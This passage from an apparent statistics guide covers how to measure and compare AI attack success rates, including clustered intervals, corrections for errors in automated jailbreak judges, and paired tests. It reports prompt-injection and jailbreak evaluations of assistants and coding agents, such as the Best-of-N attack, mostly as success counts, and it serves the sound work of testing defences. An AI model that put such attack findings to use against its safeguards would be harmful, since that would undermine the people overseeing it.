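Pr(k successes) = C(m, k) × B(k + dθ, m − k + d(1 − θ)) / B(dθ, d(1 − θ)),

where B(x, y) is the Beta function, the constant that makes a Beta distribution's total probability equal 1. A Bayesian analysis puts priors on θ and d, then multiplies these probabilities over the scenarios. Bowyer and colleagues do it by drawing many pairs of θ and d from the priors and weighting each pair by how well it explains the results:

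```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import betabinom

k = np.array([15] + [0] * 13)    # successes in each scenario
m = np.full(14, 200)             # attempts at each scenario

# Clustered standard error
rate = k.sum() / m.sum()
se = np.sqrt(((k - m * rate) ** 2).sum()) / m.sum()    # 0.0052

# Beta-binomial credible interval
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
theta = rng.uniform(0, 1, 200_000)
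d = rng.gamma(1, 1, 200_000)
fit = betabinom.logpmf(k[:, None], m[:, None],
                       d * theta, d * (1 - theta)).sum(axis=0)
weight = np.exp(fit - fit.max())
draws = rng.choice(theta, 200_000, p=weight / weight.sum())
np.percentile(draws, [2.5, 97.5])
```

With these priors, the upper limit for the Opus 5 result is above 10%, although only 0.54% of attempts succeeded. The limit is so high because the test had only 14 scenarios. If attacks always succeeded in one scenario in ten, a test of this size would include none of those scenarios 23% of the time. The clustered standard error gives a much lower limit because it estimates the spread between scenarios only from the 14 in the test. A tester with good reason to think that such extreme scenarios are rare can use a prior that favours smaller values of ρ, and should state it.

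*Hierarchical models* extend the same idea to several kinds of grouping at once. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which novices attempted five laboratory tasks, either with a language model or with only the internet. Results could be related because they came from the same person or the same task, so the main model included an effect for each participant's skill and used *partial pooling* across tasks. Partial pooling moves each task's estimate towards the overall average, most strongly where data are scarce. An attack test has a similar structure when the same tricks recur across scenarios. The simpler methods can use only one grouping, so the tester should choose the broadest one within which results are related. For example, if 40 scenarios are variations on five templates, there may be only five clusters.

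### Testing the methods by simulation

Bowyer and colleagues included clustered questions in their simulations of interval coverage. For each artificial test, they drew an overall success rate uniformly between 0% and 100% and a concentration d from a Gamma(1, 1) distribution. They then drew a success rate for each cluster and an outcome for each question. They used the same sample sizes as for independent questions.

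Only the Bayesian beta-binomial method had the right coverage at every sample size. Methods that ignored the clusters did badly, including Wilson and Clopper–Pearson, which had worked well for independent questions. Clustered standard errors also failed in small tests, because they need enough clusters to estimate the variation between clusters and also rely on a normal approximation.

The simulation put methods that ignored clusters at a severe disadvantage, because ρ exceeds 0.5 in 63% of the artificial tests with that distribution for d. It also favoured the winning Bayesian method, which used the same model and priors that had generated the data. The team tried other ways of generating the data and found that Bayesian coverage generally didn't fall below that of the standard methods. Like the earlier simulations, though, this one provides little evidence about attacks that succeed less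 than 1% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues also say they know of no readily available non-Bayesian method for this kind of clustered data. Clopper–Pearson with an effective sample size is one candidate. Survey statisticians use a version of it, but the simulation didn't include it.

### Four flagged prompts out of 328

Anthropic's *Claude 2* announcement describes an internal evaluation on a large set of harmful prompts, with automated scoring and regular manual checks. The Claude 2 model card reports four flagged prompts out of 328, with five responses to each prompt.

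If each prompt is a trial, the observed rate is 1.2%, with a Wilson interval of 0.5% to 3.1%. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the four flagged prompts could have produced anywhere from 4 to 20 harmful responses out of 1,640, so the observed rate per response is between 0.24% and 1.22%. The Wilson intervals for these two extremes, with no allowance for clustering, are 0.1% to 0.6% and 0.8% to 1.9%, which don't overlap.

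The rule for flagging a prompt also matters. If flagging required three harmful responses out of five, each of the other 324 prompts could have produced one or two without being flagged. No statistical method can recover the missing counts. A list of how many prompts had each number of harmful responses, from zero to five, would have been enough to calculate both rates and estimate ρ.

### No successes in 720 attempts

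In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned. It used 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one ten times. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

The zero-count formula gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.42% for 720 independent attempts and 4.1% for 72 scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, the 4.1% bound holds for the rate per attempt whatever the value of ρ, because that rate can't exceed the rate within ten attempts. The 0.42% bound is correct only if ρ is zero.

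For values of ρ in between, the bound depends on the method:

| ρ | Effective sample size | Bound from effective sample size | Bound from beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.42% | 0.42% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.79% | 0.59% |
| 0.3 | 195 | 1.5% | 0.96% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| 0.8 | 88 | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% | 4.1% |

The beta-binomial bounds are lower because they use the probability that all ten attempts on a scenario fail, while the design effect describes only the variance. The bounds also depend on the assumption that the rates follow a Beta distribution.

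The test can't show which row applies, because 720 failures look the same whether the scenarios are equally hard or vary widely in difficulty. A Bayesian analysis relies on its prior for this information. The priors that Bowyer and colleagues used give an upper bound of about 2.5%, and priors that favoured a lower ρ would give a lower figure.

Results from another system offer a rough guide to ρ. In the same evaluation, 5.83% of attempts (42 of 720) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its comparable Auto-review mode. Those successes could have come from as few as five scenarios, which would put ρ close to 1 for that system, or from as many as 42, which would show no sign of positive correlation. Anthropic's announcement gives only the overall rate, so readers can't tell which is closer to the truth. Even with a breakdown by scenario, the value for GPT-5.6 Sol might not apply to Claude.

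Without a good estimate of ρ, 4.1% is the bound to report, along with the counts of 0 in 720 attempts and 0 in 72 scenarios. This bound applies only to attacks like those in the test, which Trajectory Labs had optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that an attack from outside the set later succeeded in most of a small number of runs.

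## Allowing for errors in judging success

The methods so far treat every recorded outcome as correct. But in tests with thousands of trials, the judge is usually a keyword rule or another language model, and both make mistakes. When successful attacks are rare, even a good judge's mistakes can outnumber them.

### How judge errors change the observed rate

A judge has two error rates that matter here. The *true-positive rate* (TPR, also called sensitivity or recall) is the share of successful attacks that the judge flags as successful. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it flags by mistake. If attacks succeed with probability p, the judge correctly flags a share TPR × p of all trials and wrongly flags a share FPR × (1 − p), so

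expected observed rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p).

Suppose the true rate is 0.1%, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 1%. Among 10,000 trials, about ten attacks succeed, and the judge flags nine of them. It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 failed attacks. The observed rate is therefore about 109 in 10,000, or 1.09%, and about 92% of the flags are false. If a fix halved the true rate, the observed rate would fall only to about 1.04%.

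The same judge makes a very vulnerable system look safer than it is. False flags and missed successes cancel out when FPR × (1 − p) = (1 − TPR) × p, where p is the true attack success rate. For this judge, that happens when p is about 9%. Above that rate, missed successes outnumber false flags.

### How often judges are wrong

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human majority votes on 596 responses. A classifier trained for the task found 97% of the harmful responses (its true positive rate, or TPR), and 83.5% of its flags were correct (its *precision*). Three general chat models used as judges had similar precision, 81% to 94%, but found only 6% to 65% of the harmful responses. The observed rate equals the true rate times TPR divided by precision, so the classifier overstated the rate by about a sixth, while the worst chat model gave a rate less than a tenth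 of the true one.

False flags were far more common in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which tested five kinds of attack on four open-weight models. Human reviewers labelled 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful and found 5,205 (78%) harmless. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmless and harmful responses.) The reviewers counted a response as harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work, so their standard wasn't especially demanding.

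Four other judges then did little better than chance on a balanced subset of these responses. This is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems, because one judge had already flagged every response in the set as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that are easy to classify. The reviewers also labelled no unflagged responses, so we can't tell from the study how many harmful ones the first judge missed.

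The paper's more useful finding is that a judge's false flags add up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of failed attempts as successes, independently of one another, an attacker who makes 100 failed attempts at a request has a 63% chance of getting at least one false flag. The Best-of-N attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one of the paper's comparisons, it had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false flags.

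Both papers recommend multiplying the observed rate by the judge's precision. This removes false flags but doesn't add back missed successes, so it estimates TPR × p, not p. The precision also has to be measured on the same test, because it depends on the true rate. The judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% has a precision of 91% if the true rate is 10%, but only 8% if it is 0.1%.

### Changing the judge

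In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) measured how much a reported rate depends on the judge. They used Garak, a popular open-source tool that attacks a model automatically and reports success rates. They ran 25 of its attack categories against three models, with up to 100 prompts per category and three repeats, which gave about 23,000 responses. They scored each response with both Garak's own judges, which are mostly keyword and pattern rules, and a language model, Grok-4.1.

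Grok and Garak's judges disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. Erez and colleagues then had GPT-5.2 check the responses in those 22 categories. Grok agreed with it 89% of the time and Garak's judges 72%. Garak's judges still did better than Grok in four categories, so replacing all of them would have made some results worse. A majority vote of three language models did slightly worse than Grok alone. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong, so agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right.

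According to the paper's summary, scores can vary by up to "±33%" (percentage points) depending on the judge. The error bars extend above and below the observed rate by the percentage of responses on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed. If they disagreed on 33% of responses, the bar around an observed rate of 50% would run from 17% to 83%.

However, the rate moves by the full 33 points only if every disagreement goes the same way, and disagreements can partly cancel. In the paper's check of GPT-5.2 against one human's labels for 200 responses, GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged ten as successes and missed four real ones. It was wrong on 7% of responses, but the attack success rate based on its labels was only three points too high. The 33 points are therefore a worst case for replacing one model judge with another, and they don't include sampling error.

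Using one judge throughout doesn't make a comparison fair either. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, scored by a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge's average score is 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other. The error rates that produce these figures are:

| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Expected observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
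| System A | 76% | 16% | 80% | 46% |
| System B | 90% | 30% | 80% | 60% |

A judge's error rates can differ between real systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which judges often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Attacks that add strings of nonsense may also provoke garbled answers that judges misread. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each system and attack method. When attack success rates are low, a much smaller difference in judge error is enough to make a comparison misleading. If two systems both have a true success rate of 0.1%, and the judge's false positive rate is 0.5% on one and 1.5% on the other, their observed rates will be about 0.6% and 1.6%.

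### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the judge's error rates are known, a tester can solve the formula for the expected observed rate to get p. With q̂ as the observed rate, the estimate is

p̂ = (q̂ − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. For 109 flags in 10,000 trials, it gives (0.0109 − 0.01) / 0.89, or 0.10%, which is correct.

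But testers have to estimate the error rates, usually by running the judge on a *calibration set* of responses that people have labelled. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance when the set contains m₁ successful and m₀ failed attacks:

Var(p̂) = [ q̂(1 − q̂)/n + p̂² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − p̂)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ ] / (TPR − FPR)².

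The three terms in the brackets come from uncertainty in the test itself, in the TPR and in the FPR. For rare events p̂² is tiny and (1 − p̂)² is close to 1, so uncertainty in the FPR adds far more to the variance than uncertainty in the TPR. Suppose the calibration set has 100 successful attacks, of which the judge flags 90, and 1,000 failed ones, of which it flags 10. The standard error is then 0.37 percentage points, almost four times the estimate, and 90% of the variance comes from the FPR. Running more trials would barely reduce the standard error. Even with unlimited trials, reducing it to 0.05 points would require about 50,000 labelled failed attacks.

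The estimate is also very sensitive to small changes in the calibration results. If the judge had flagged 12 of the 1,000 failed attacks instead of ten, the corrected rate would be −0.12%, and with eight it would be 0.33%. In this example the estimate would be negative more than a third of the time. Because the correction divides by TPR − FPR, it magnifies errors more when the judge is poor and the two rates are close together.

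Baxter (2020), in *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test*, found the same problem in a survey of Covid-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California. Of 3,330 people tested, 50 (1.5%) were positive. The test had given two false positives among 401 people known to have no antibodies. A standard approximation that allows for uncertain error rates put the true rate, weighted to match the county's population, between 1.74% and 3.88%. Baxter's full Bayesian calculation gave 0.09% to 3.51%. Two false positives in 401 are compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 1.8%, which could explain every positive result.

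Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language models used as judges. Their interval uses this variance, but adds a few artificial successes and failures to each count, as in the Agresti–Coull method, and cuts off limits below 0% or above 100%. For the example with 109 flags, the interval runs from 0% to about 0.8%. It contains the true rate, but the cut-off at zero hides how imprecise the estimate is. In their simulations the interval had close to 95% coverage, but they tested true rates in steps of five percentage points, with none between 0% and 5%.

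Sometimes a tester only needs to show that the true rate is below a limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) calculate the share of trials the judge would flag if the true rate were at the limit, then lower that figure to allow for uncertainty in both the test and the judge's error rates. With the same calibration set, a system passes a 1% limit at 95% confidence if the judge flags fewer than about 1.3% of trials, so 109 flags in 10,000 would pass. For a 0.5% limit, the judge would have to flag fewer than 0.9%, and even a perfectly safe system would usually fail because the judge flags 1% of failed attacks.

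### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) also combines a large set of judged trials with a small set labelled by people, but it doesn't estimate the TPR and FPR. It takes the judge's average on the large set and subtracts the judge's average error on the small one:

p̂ = (judge's rate on the large set) − (judge's rate − human rate, both on the labelled set).

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate and adds only part of what the judge contributes:

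p̂ = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the labelled set).

The tester chooses λ to minimise the variance. If the judge is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels, so it doesn't become unstable as the Rogan–Gladen estimate does.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. When successes are rare, however, it matters more how each method compares with using the human labels alone. This table applies their variance formulas to a true rate of 0.1%, the same judge, 10,000 judged trials and 1,000 human labels. The last row is a separate calculation for a design that allocates the labels differently.

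| Use of the 1,000 human labels | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Label random trials and ignore the judge | 0.10 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.37 |
| PPI | 0.33 |
| PPI++ | 0.10 |
| Label every flagged trial, then a random sample of the rest | 0.045 |

Rogan–Gladen and PPI are both worse than using no judge, and PPI++ is only about 3% better. The Rogan–Gladen figure is slightly optimistic, because 1,000 random trials would include only about one successful attack, too few to estimate the TPR. By Lee and colleagues' criterion, Rogan–Gladen with this judge beats human labels alone only if the true rate is above about 1.4%. Lee and colleagues tested seven language models as judges of which of two chatbot answers people preferred, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone.

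Researchers also disagree about which correction is safer when the calibration data differ from the test data. Lee and colleagues favour Rogan–Gladen because, unlike PPI, it still works if successes are more common in the calibration set, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both sets. If half of the calibration set were successful attacks, PPI without reweighting would estimate the true rate of 0.1% as about 5.6%.

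*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that assuming a judge has the same error rates for two models can reverse their ranking when the rates actually differ. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Rogan–Gladen with one shared set of judge error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but made the gap about three times too large. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's TPR − FPR for each model, with an interval, and making weaker claims if it is low or differs between models. For attack tests, this is a reason to label outputs from the system under test rather than rely on a judge's published error rates.

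### Checking flagged and unflagged trials by hand

The procedure in the last row of the table is best when successes are rare. Nearly all the trials labeled in a random sample would be obvious refusals, while the flagged trials are few and contain most of the successes.

First, people check every response the judge flagged against the written definition of success. In the example, they read 109 responses and confirm nine as successes. This removes the false flags, so the judge's false positive rate no longer affects the result.

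Next, they audit a random sample of the 9,891 unflagged trials to look for successes that the judge missed. If M successes remain among U unflagged trials, the chance that a random audit of a trials finds none is

C(U − M, a) / C(U, a).

The 95% upper bound on M is the largest value for which this chance is at least 5%. The rule of three gives a quick approximation, 3 × U / a.

| Unflagged trials audited, with no success found | Missed successes still possible | Total possible, with the nine confirmed | Share of 10,000 trials |
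|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 | 299 | 2.99% |
| 300 | 96 | 105 | 1.05% |
| 1,000 | 28 | 37 | 0.37% |
| 3,000 | 8 | 17 | 0.17% |
| 9,891 | 0 | 9 | 0.09% |

An audit of 100 trials sounds diligent but leaves room for more than 30 times as many missed successes as confirmed ones. SciPy can do the calculation, including for audits that do find something:

```python
from scipy.stats import hypergeom

unflagged, audited, found = 9891, 1000, 0
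missed = found
while hypergeom.cdf(found, unflagged, missed + 1, audited) >= 0.05:
    missed += 1
missed    # 28; with found = 1 it is 44
```

The bound on missed successes holds even if the trials are related, because the auditor picks which ones to check at random from a fixed list. However, it covers only these 10,000 trials. To bound the true rate, the tester can split the 5% allowance for error equally between the bound on missed successes and the bound on the rate. If an audit of 1,000 trials finds no missed successes, the 97.5% upper bound on the number missed is 34, which brings the total to at most 43. The one-sided 97.5% Clopper–Pearson bound for 43 successes in 10,000 trials is about 0.58%, which is a valid 95% bound on the true rate if the trials are independent. If they are related, the tester needs the wider intervals for clusters.

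Trials that the judge nearly flagged, or on which a second judge disagrees, are good places to look for more missed successes. They aren't a random sample, though, so testers need a separate random audit to calculate the bound. Testers can also measure the judge's TPR by adding known successful attacks to the trials it scores. This gives little information about unfamiliar kinds of success, which the judge may be most likely to miss.

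Reviewers make mistakes too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* checked 90 labelling assignments and found 95% agreement on whether responses were harmful. If a reviewer wrongly accepts 1% of failed attacks, reviewing 100 false flags adds about one false success to the nine real ones. The same reviewer would wrongly report about ten missed successes in a 1,000-trial audit that contained none. A second person should therefore check every success found in an audit before anyone uses it to estimate how many the judge missed.

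## Comparing two rates

Suppose 8 of 400 attacks on a system succeed. The developer then adds a safeguard, and 2 of 400 new attacks succeed. The observed rate has dropped from 2% to 0.5%, which looks like a fourfold improvement. Assume that both tests define a trial in the same way and that the judge makes no mistakes. Could chance alone explain the drop?

There were ten successes in total. If the safeguard did nothing, each of them was equally likely to fall in either test, like a coin landing heads or tails. The probability of two or fewer heads in ten tosses is

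(1 + 10 + 45) / 1,024 = 5.5%.

A fourfold rise would have been just as surprising as a fourfold drop, so the probability of a gap this large in either direction is twice that, or 10.9%. This is a two-sided *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two true rates are equal. *Fisher's exact test* slightly refines the coin argument to account for the limited number of attacks in each test, and gives 0.107. Researchers conventionally call a difference "statistically significant" if its p-value is below 0.05, so this one isn't.

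The 790 failed attacks hardly affect the answer. The evidence comes almost entirely from the ten successes, and moving one of them matters a lot: 8 against 1 gives a p-value of 0.04. (If the tests differ in size, the coin is biased. With 400 attacks before and 1,200 after, a useless safeguard would leave three successes in four in the second test.)

### Intervals and tests for separate samples

A p-value of 0.11 doesn't show that the safeguard failed, and it gives no idea of how much the safeguard might help. An interval for the difference does. Newcombe's method combines the Wilson intervals for the two rates. If these run from l₁ to u₁ and from l₂ to u₂, and d = p̂₁ − p̂₂, the interval for the difference is

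d − √[(p̂₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p̂₂)²] to d + √[(u₁ − p̂₁)² + (p̂₂ − l₂)²].

The Wilson interval is 1.02% to 3.90% without the safeguard and 0.14% to 1.80% with it, so the interval for the drop is −0.1 to 3.4 percentage points. The safeguard may prevent three successes in every 100 attacks, or it may have no effect.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, calculated the coverage of several intervals for comparing two rates. The Wald interval was generally too narrow with fewer than 100 trials per group, and its coverage was worse for rates below 5%. Newcombe's interval had acceptable coverage with about 40 or more trials per group, even for rates close to zero.

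For a claim such as "four times safer", the tester needs an interval for the ratio of the rates. Fagerland and colleagues found that Koopman's score interval, which contains every ratio that a score test doesn't reject, almost always did better than the other approximate methods. For counts of 8 and 2, this interval runs from 0.97 to 16.6, so a system described as "four times safer" could be no safer or 16 times safer. The Python library statsmodels defaults to Newcombe's method for differences but to the adjusted log interval for ratios, which they found can have coverage well below 95%. For the same counts, the adjusted log interval runs from 0.84 to 13.8.

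Statisticians still disagree about which test to use. Fisher's test takes the total number of successes as fixed, which allows only a few p-values. With ten successes, a split of 8 against 2 gives 0.11 and 9 against 1 gives 0.02, with nothing in between, so a tester who requires a p-value below 0.05 is in effect requiring 0.02. An *unconditional exact test* lets the total vary. For every true rate that the two systems might share, it calculates the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, then uses the largest as the p-value. More p-values are possible under this test, so its actual false positive rate comes closer to the 5% allowed. Fisher's test with the mid-P adjustment used earlier for intervals is an alternative that takes less computation.

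The choice of test can change whether a difference is significant at the 5% level. Fagerland and colleagues reanalysed a trial of adrenaline for children in cardiac arrest, in which 7 of 34 survived a day on the standard dose and 1 of 34 on a high dose. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.054, an unconditional test gives 0.028 and the mid-P test gives 0.030.

Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, conclude that no method has every desirable property. With one unconditional test, 5 successes in 9 trials against 7 in 7 gives a p-value of 0.0496, and adding an eighth trial to the second group raises it above 0.05 whether that trial succeeds or fails. Standard software often computes the p-value and confidence interval for Fisher's test by different methods, so one can indicate a difference while the other doesn't. They recommend Fisher's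 test for quick calculations, an unconditional test for a better chance of detecting a real difference, and mid-P when a guaranteed error rate isn't vital.

| Purpose | Method | Result for 8 in 400 against 2 in 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Show how large the change may be | Newcombe | −0.1 to 3.4 points |
| Support a claim of "x times safer" | Koopman | 0.97 to 16.6 times |
| Simple test with a guaranteed error rate | Fisher | p = 0.107 |
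| More sensitive test with the same guarantee | Unconditional exact | p ≈ 0.06 |
| Quick test without a guarantee | Fisher mid-P | p = 0.064 |

As with intervals, testers should choose the method before they see the counts.

```python
from scipy.stats import fisher_exact, barnard_exact
from statsmodels.stats.proportion import confint_proportions_2indep

fisher_exact([[8, 392], [2, 398]])           # p = 0.107
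barnard_exact([[8, 2], [392, 398]])          # unconditional, p about 0.06

confint_proportions_2indep(8, 400, 2, 400)   # Newcombe, -0.0013 to 0.0343
confint_proportions_2indep(8, 400, 2, 400,
                           compare="ratio", method="score")   # 0.97 to 16.6
```

### The same prompts for both systems

So far the two systems have faced different attacks. If both face the same 400 prompts, the tester can compare them prompt by prompt. Prompts that beat both systems, or neither, don't help to tell them apart. *McNemar's test* uses only the *discordant* prompts, which succeed against one system and fail against the other. If b prompts beat only the old system and c beat only the new one, and the systems are equally vulnerable, each discordant prompt is a fair coin toss. The exact two-sided p-value is

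2 × Σ (j = 0 to min(b, c)) C(b + c, j) / 2^(b + c), or 1 if b = c.

The standard error of the difference between the two observed rates is

√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n.

The totals of 8 and 2 are compatible with three different sets of paired results:

| Prompts that beat both systems | Old system only | New system only | Standard error, points | Exact McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.031 |
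| 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.070 |
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.109 |

With separate samples, the standard error would be 0.78 points. If both prompts that succeed against the new system also succeed against the old one, pairing lowers it to 0.61, and separate samples would need about 665 prompts per system to match that. If no prompt succeeds against both, pairing doesn't reduce the standard error. Readers can't tell from "2.0% and 0.5%" which case applies, so reports of paired tests should include b and c, the numbers of prompts that succeed against only one of the two systems.

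The gain can be much larger when attacks succeed more often. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) compares the "text" and "decoy" versions of the same 100 attack prompts, with a defence in place. In one comparison on Claude Sonnet 4.6, successes fell from 52 with the text version to 28 with the decoy version, with a McNemar p-value of 0.000003. That p-value implies that 26 prompts worked only in the text version and two only in the decoy version. Fisher's test, which would treat the two sets of results as separate samples, would give about 0.001.

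In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) deliberately used Fisher's exact test, which assumes independent samples, on paired data. They ran AI agents as attackers and defenders in 23 hacking contests, each between two teams. Defenders patched a weakness in 54.3% of the 46 team deployments, and attackers gained access in 28.3% (p = 0.019). The researchers acknowledge the pairing but argue that ignoring it is conservative. That is true only if paired outcomes tend to agree. If a successful patch makes a break-in less likely, the outcomes tend to differ, and ignoring the pairing makes the p-value too small. Both teams in a contest also faced identical machines, so the 46 deployments aren't independent.

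McNemar's test also has a mid-P version. When b and c differ, it subtracts the probability of the observed split, C(b + c, b) / 2^(b + c), from the exact p-value. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs and no true difference. At a nominal 5%, the exact test wrongly found a difference 2% of the time on average. The mid-P test's error rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%, so Fagerland and colleagues advise against reporting the exact test.

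The mid-P test is a little too lenient for safety claims. If five prompts are discordant and all five favour the new system, the mid-P value is 0.031. But two equally vulnerable systems would split five discordant prompts 5–0 one way or the other 6.25% of the time. The mid-P test keeps its overall error rate below 5% only because the rate is lower for other numbers of discordant prompts. A developer who wants a guarantee that the error rate stays below 5% for any number of discordant prompts should use the exact test, which gives 0.0625 here.

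McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent. *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (2026) compares prompts for spotting doctored face photographs, using three attacks on each of 40 people. In one comparison, the new prompt did better on 15 attacks and worse on none, for a p-value of 0.00006. Attacks on the same person are related, so the paper's main analysis resamples people rather than individual attacks. Counting each person once gives 13 in favour of the new prompt and none against, for a p-value of 0.0002. The difference is still significant, but a closer result might not have been.

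### Overlapping intervals

Checking whether two systems' confidence intervals overlap is an unreliable way to compare them, though many readers do it. For 8 successes in 400 attempts and 1 in 400, the 95% Wilson intervals are 1.0% to 3.9% and 0.04% to 1.4%. These intervals overlap, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.04.

Two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the rates is significant, because two independent errors are seldom both extreme in opposite directions. The intervals stop overlapping when the difference exceeds 1.96 × (SE₁ + SE₂), but the difference is already significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²). If the two standard errors are equal, these thresholds are 3.92 and 2.77 times the standard error, so intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006.

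Greenland and colleagues describe two shortcuts that work, at least approximately, for independent samples. If the intervals don't overlap, the p-value is below 0.05, and if one interval contains the other system's observed rate, it is above 0.05. Neither shortcut settles the case of 8 against 2, so the tester has to calculate an interval for the difference. With paired data the second shortcut can fail, because the separate intervals don't show which prompts beat both systems.

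An interval for the difference that includes zero doesn't show that the rates are equal. To claim that a new version is no worse, a developer should first state the smallest increase that would matter, then show that the whole interval for the increase lies below it.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

The *power* of a comparison is the chance that it will find a significant difference if there really is one of a given size. For two separate samples of n prompts each, an approximate formula is

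n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where z_α is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level and 1.96 for a two-sided one, and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power. To detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%, this gives 6.18 × 0.014875 / 0.000025, or 3,679 prompts per system for a one-sided test. Kaur reports the same figure.

| True rates | Prompts per system, one-sided | Prompts per system, two-sided |
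|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25% | 44 | 55 |
| 10% and 5% | 341 | 432 |
| 2% and 1% | 1,824 | 2,316 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 3,679 | 4,670 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 37,065 | 47,055 |

At low rates, the one-sided figure always comes to about 37 expected successes against the weaker system and half as many against the other.

Kaur simulated the power of existing benchmarks to detect a fall in the rate from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, has 22.6% power, and HarmBench, with 400, has 18.7%. Even the largest of the eight sets, with 2,100 questions, reaches only 59.3%. With Fisher's test, the power at 520 prompts is lower, about 13%. Comparing two systems is much harder than bounding the rate of one, for which 520 trials without a failure are enough to rule out a 1% rate. Kaur warns against judging a benchmark by its power alone.

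Running the same prompts against both systems can reduce the number of prompts needed. In the best case, where every prompt that succeeds against the safer system also succeeds against the weaker one, about 1,350 shared prompts give a one-sided McNemar test 80% power to detect the same fall.

Low power also makes significant results misleading. With 520 prompts per system and true rates of 1% and 0.5%, nearly every result that passes Fisher's one-sided test shows at least a threefold drop, because smaller drops aren't significant with so few successes. A developer who publishes only significant improvements would therefore overstate them. The opening example is underpowered too. If the safeguard truly cut the rate from 2% to 0.5%, two tests of 400 attacks each would give a two-sided Fisher p-value below 0.05 only about 36% of the time.

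Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that common safety datasets, with 100 to 500 prompts, are too small to compare systems reliably. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% interval is 42% to 58%, before allowing for any other source of error. As a case study they took OpenAI's claim that its o1 model improved on existing models in two ways at once, by refusing more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. They estimated the counts from a published chart:

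| Test | o1 correct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet correct | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 313 harmful requests | 274 | 247 | 0.004 |
| 250 harmless requests | 232 | 222 | 0.12 |

The second difference isn't significant, so they conclude that these public datasets don't support the double claim. They still accept the claim because OpenAI also had larger internal tests. The first difference depends on the judge, since human labels gave 92% and 90% (p = 0.38).

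Beyer and colleagues used a test for separate samples, although both models faced the same prompts. McNemar's exact test, which is for paired results, would give a p-value of about 0.04 or less if Claude also failed on at least 13 of the 18 harmless requests that o1 got wrong. The published totals aren't detailed enough to show whether it did, so the dataset may have been large enough to detect a difference between the models.

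Beyer and colleagues also give reasons to use small datasets. Strong attacks can need hundreds of thousands of model computations per prompt, and 50 prompts are enough to show that an attack nearly always works. The table of sample sizes shows that a few hundred prompts can separate a system that fails half the time from one that fails a quarter of the time, but are too few to rank well-defended systems with rates around 1%.

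### Testing many categories at once

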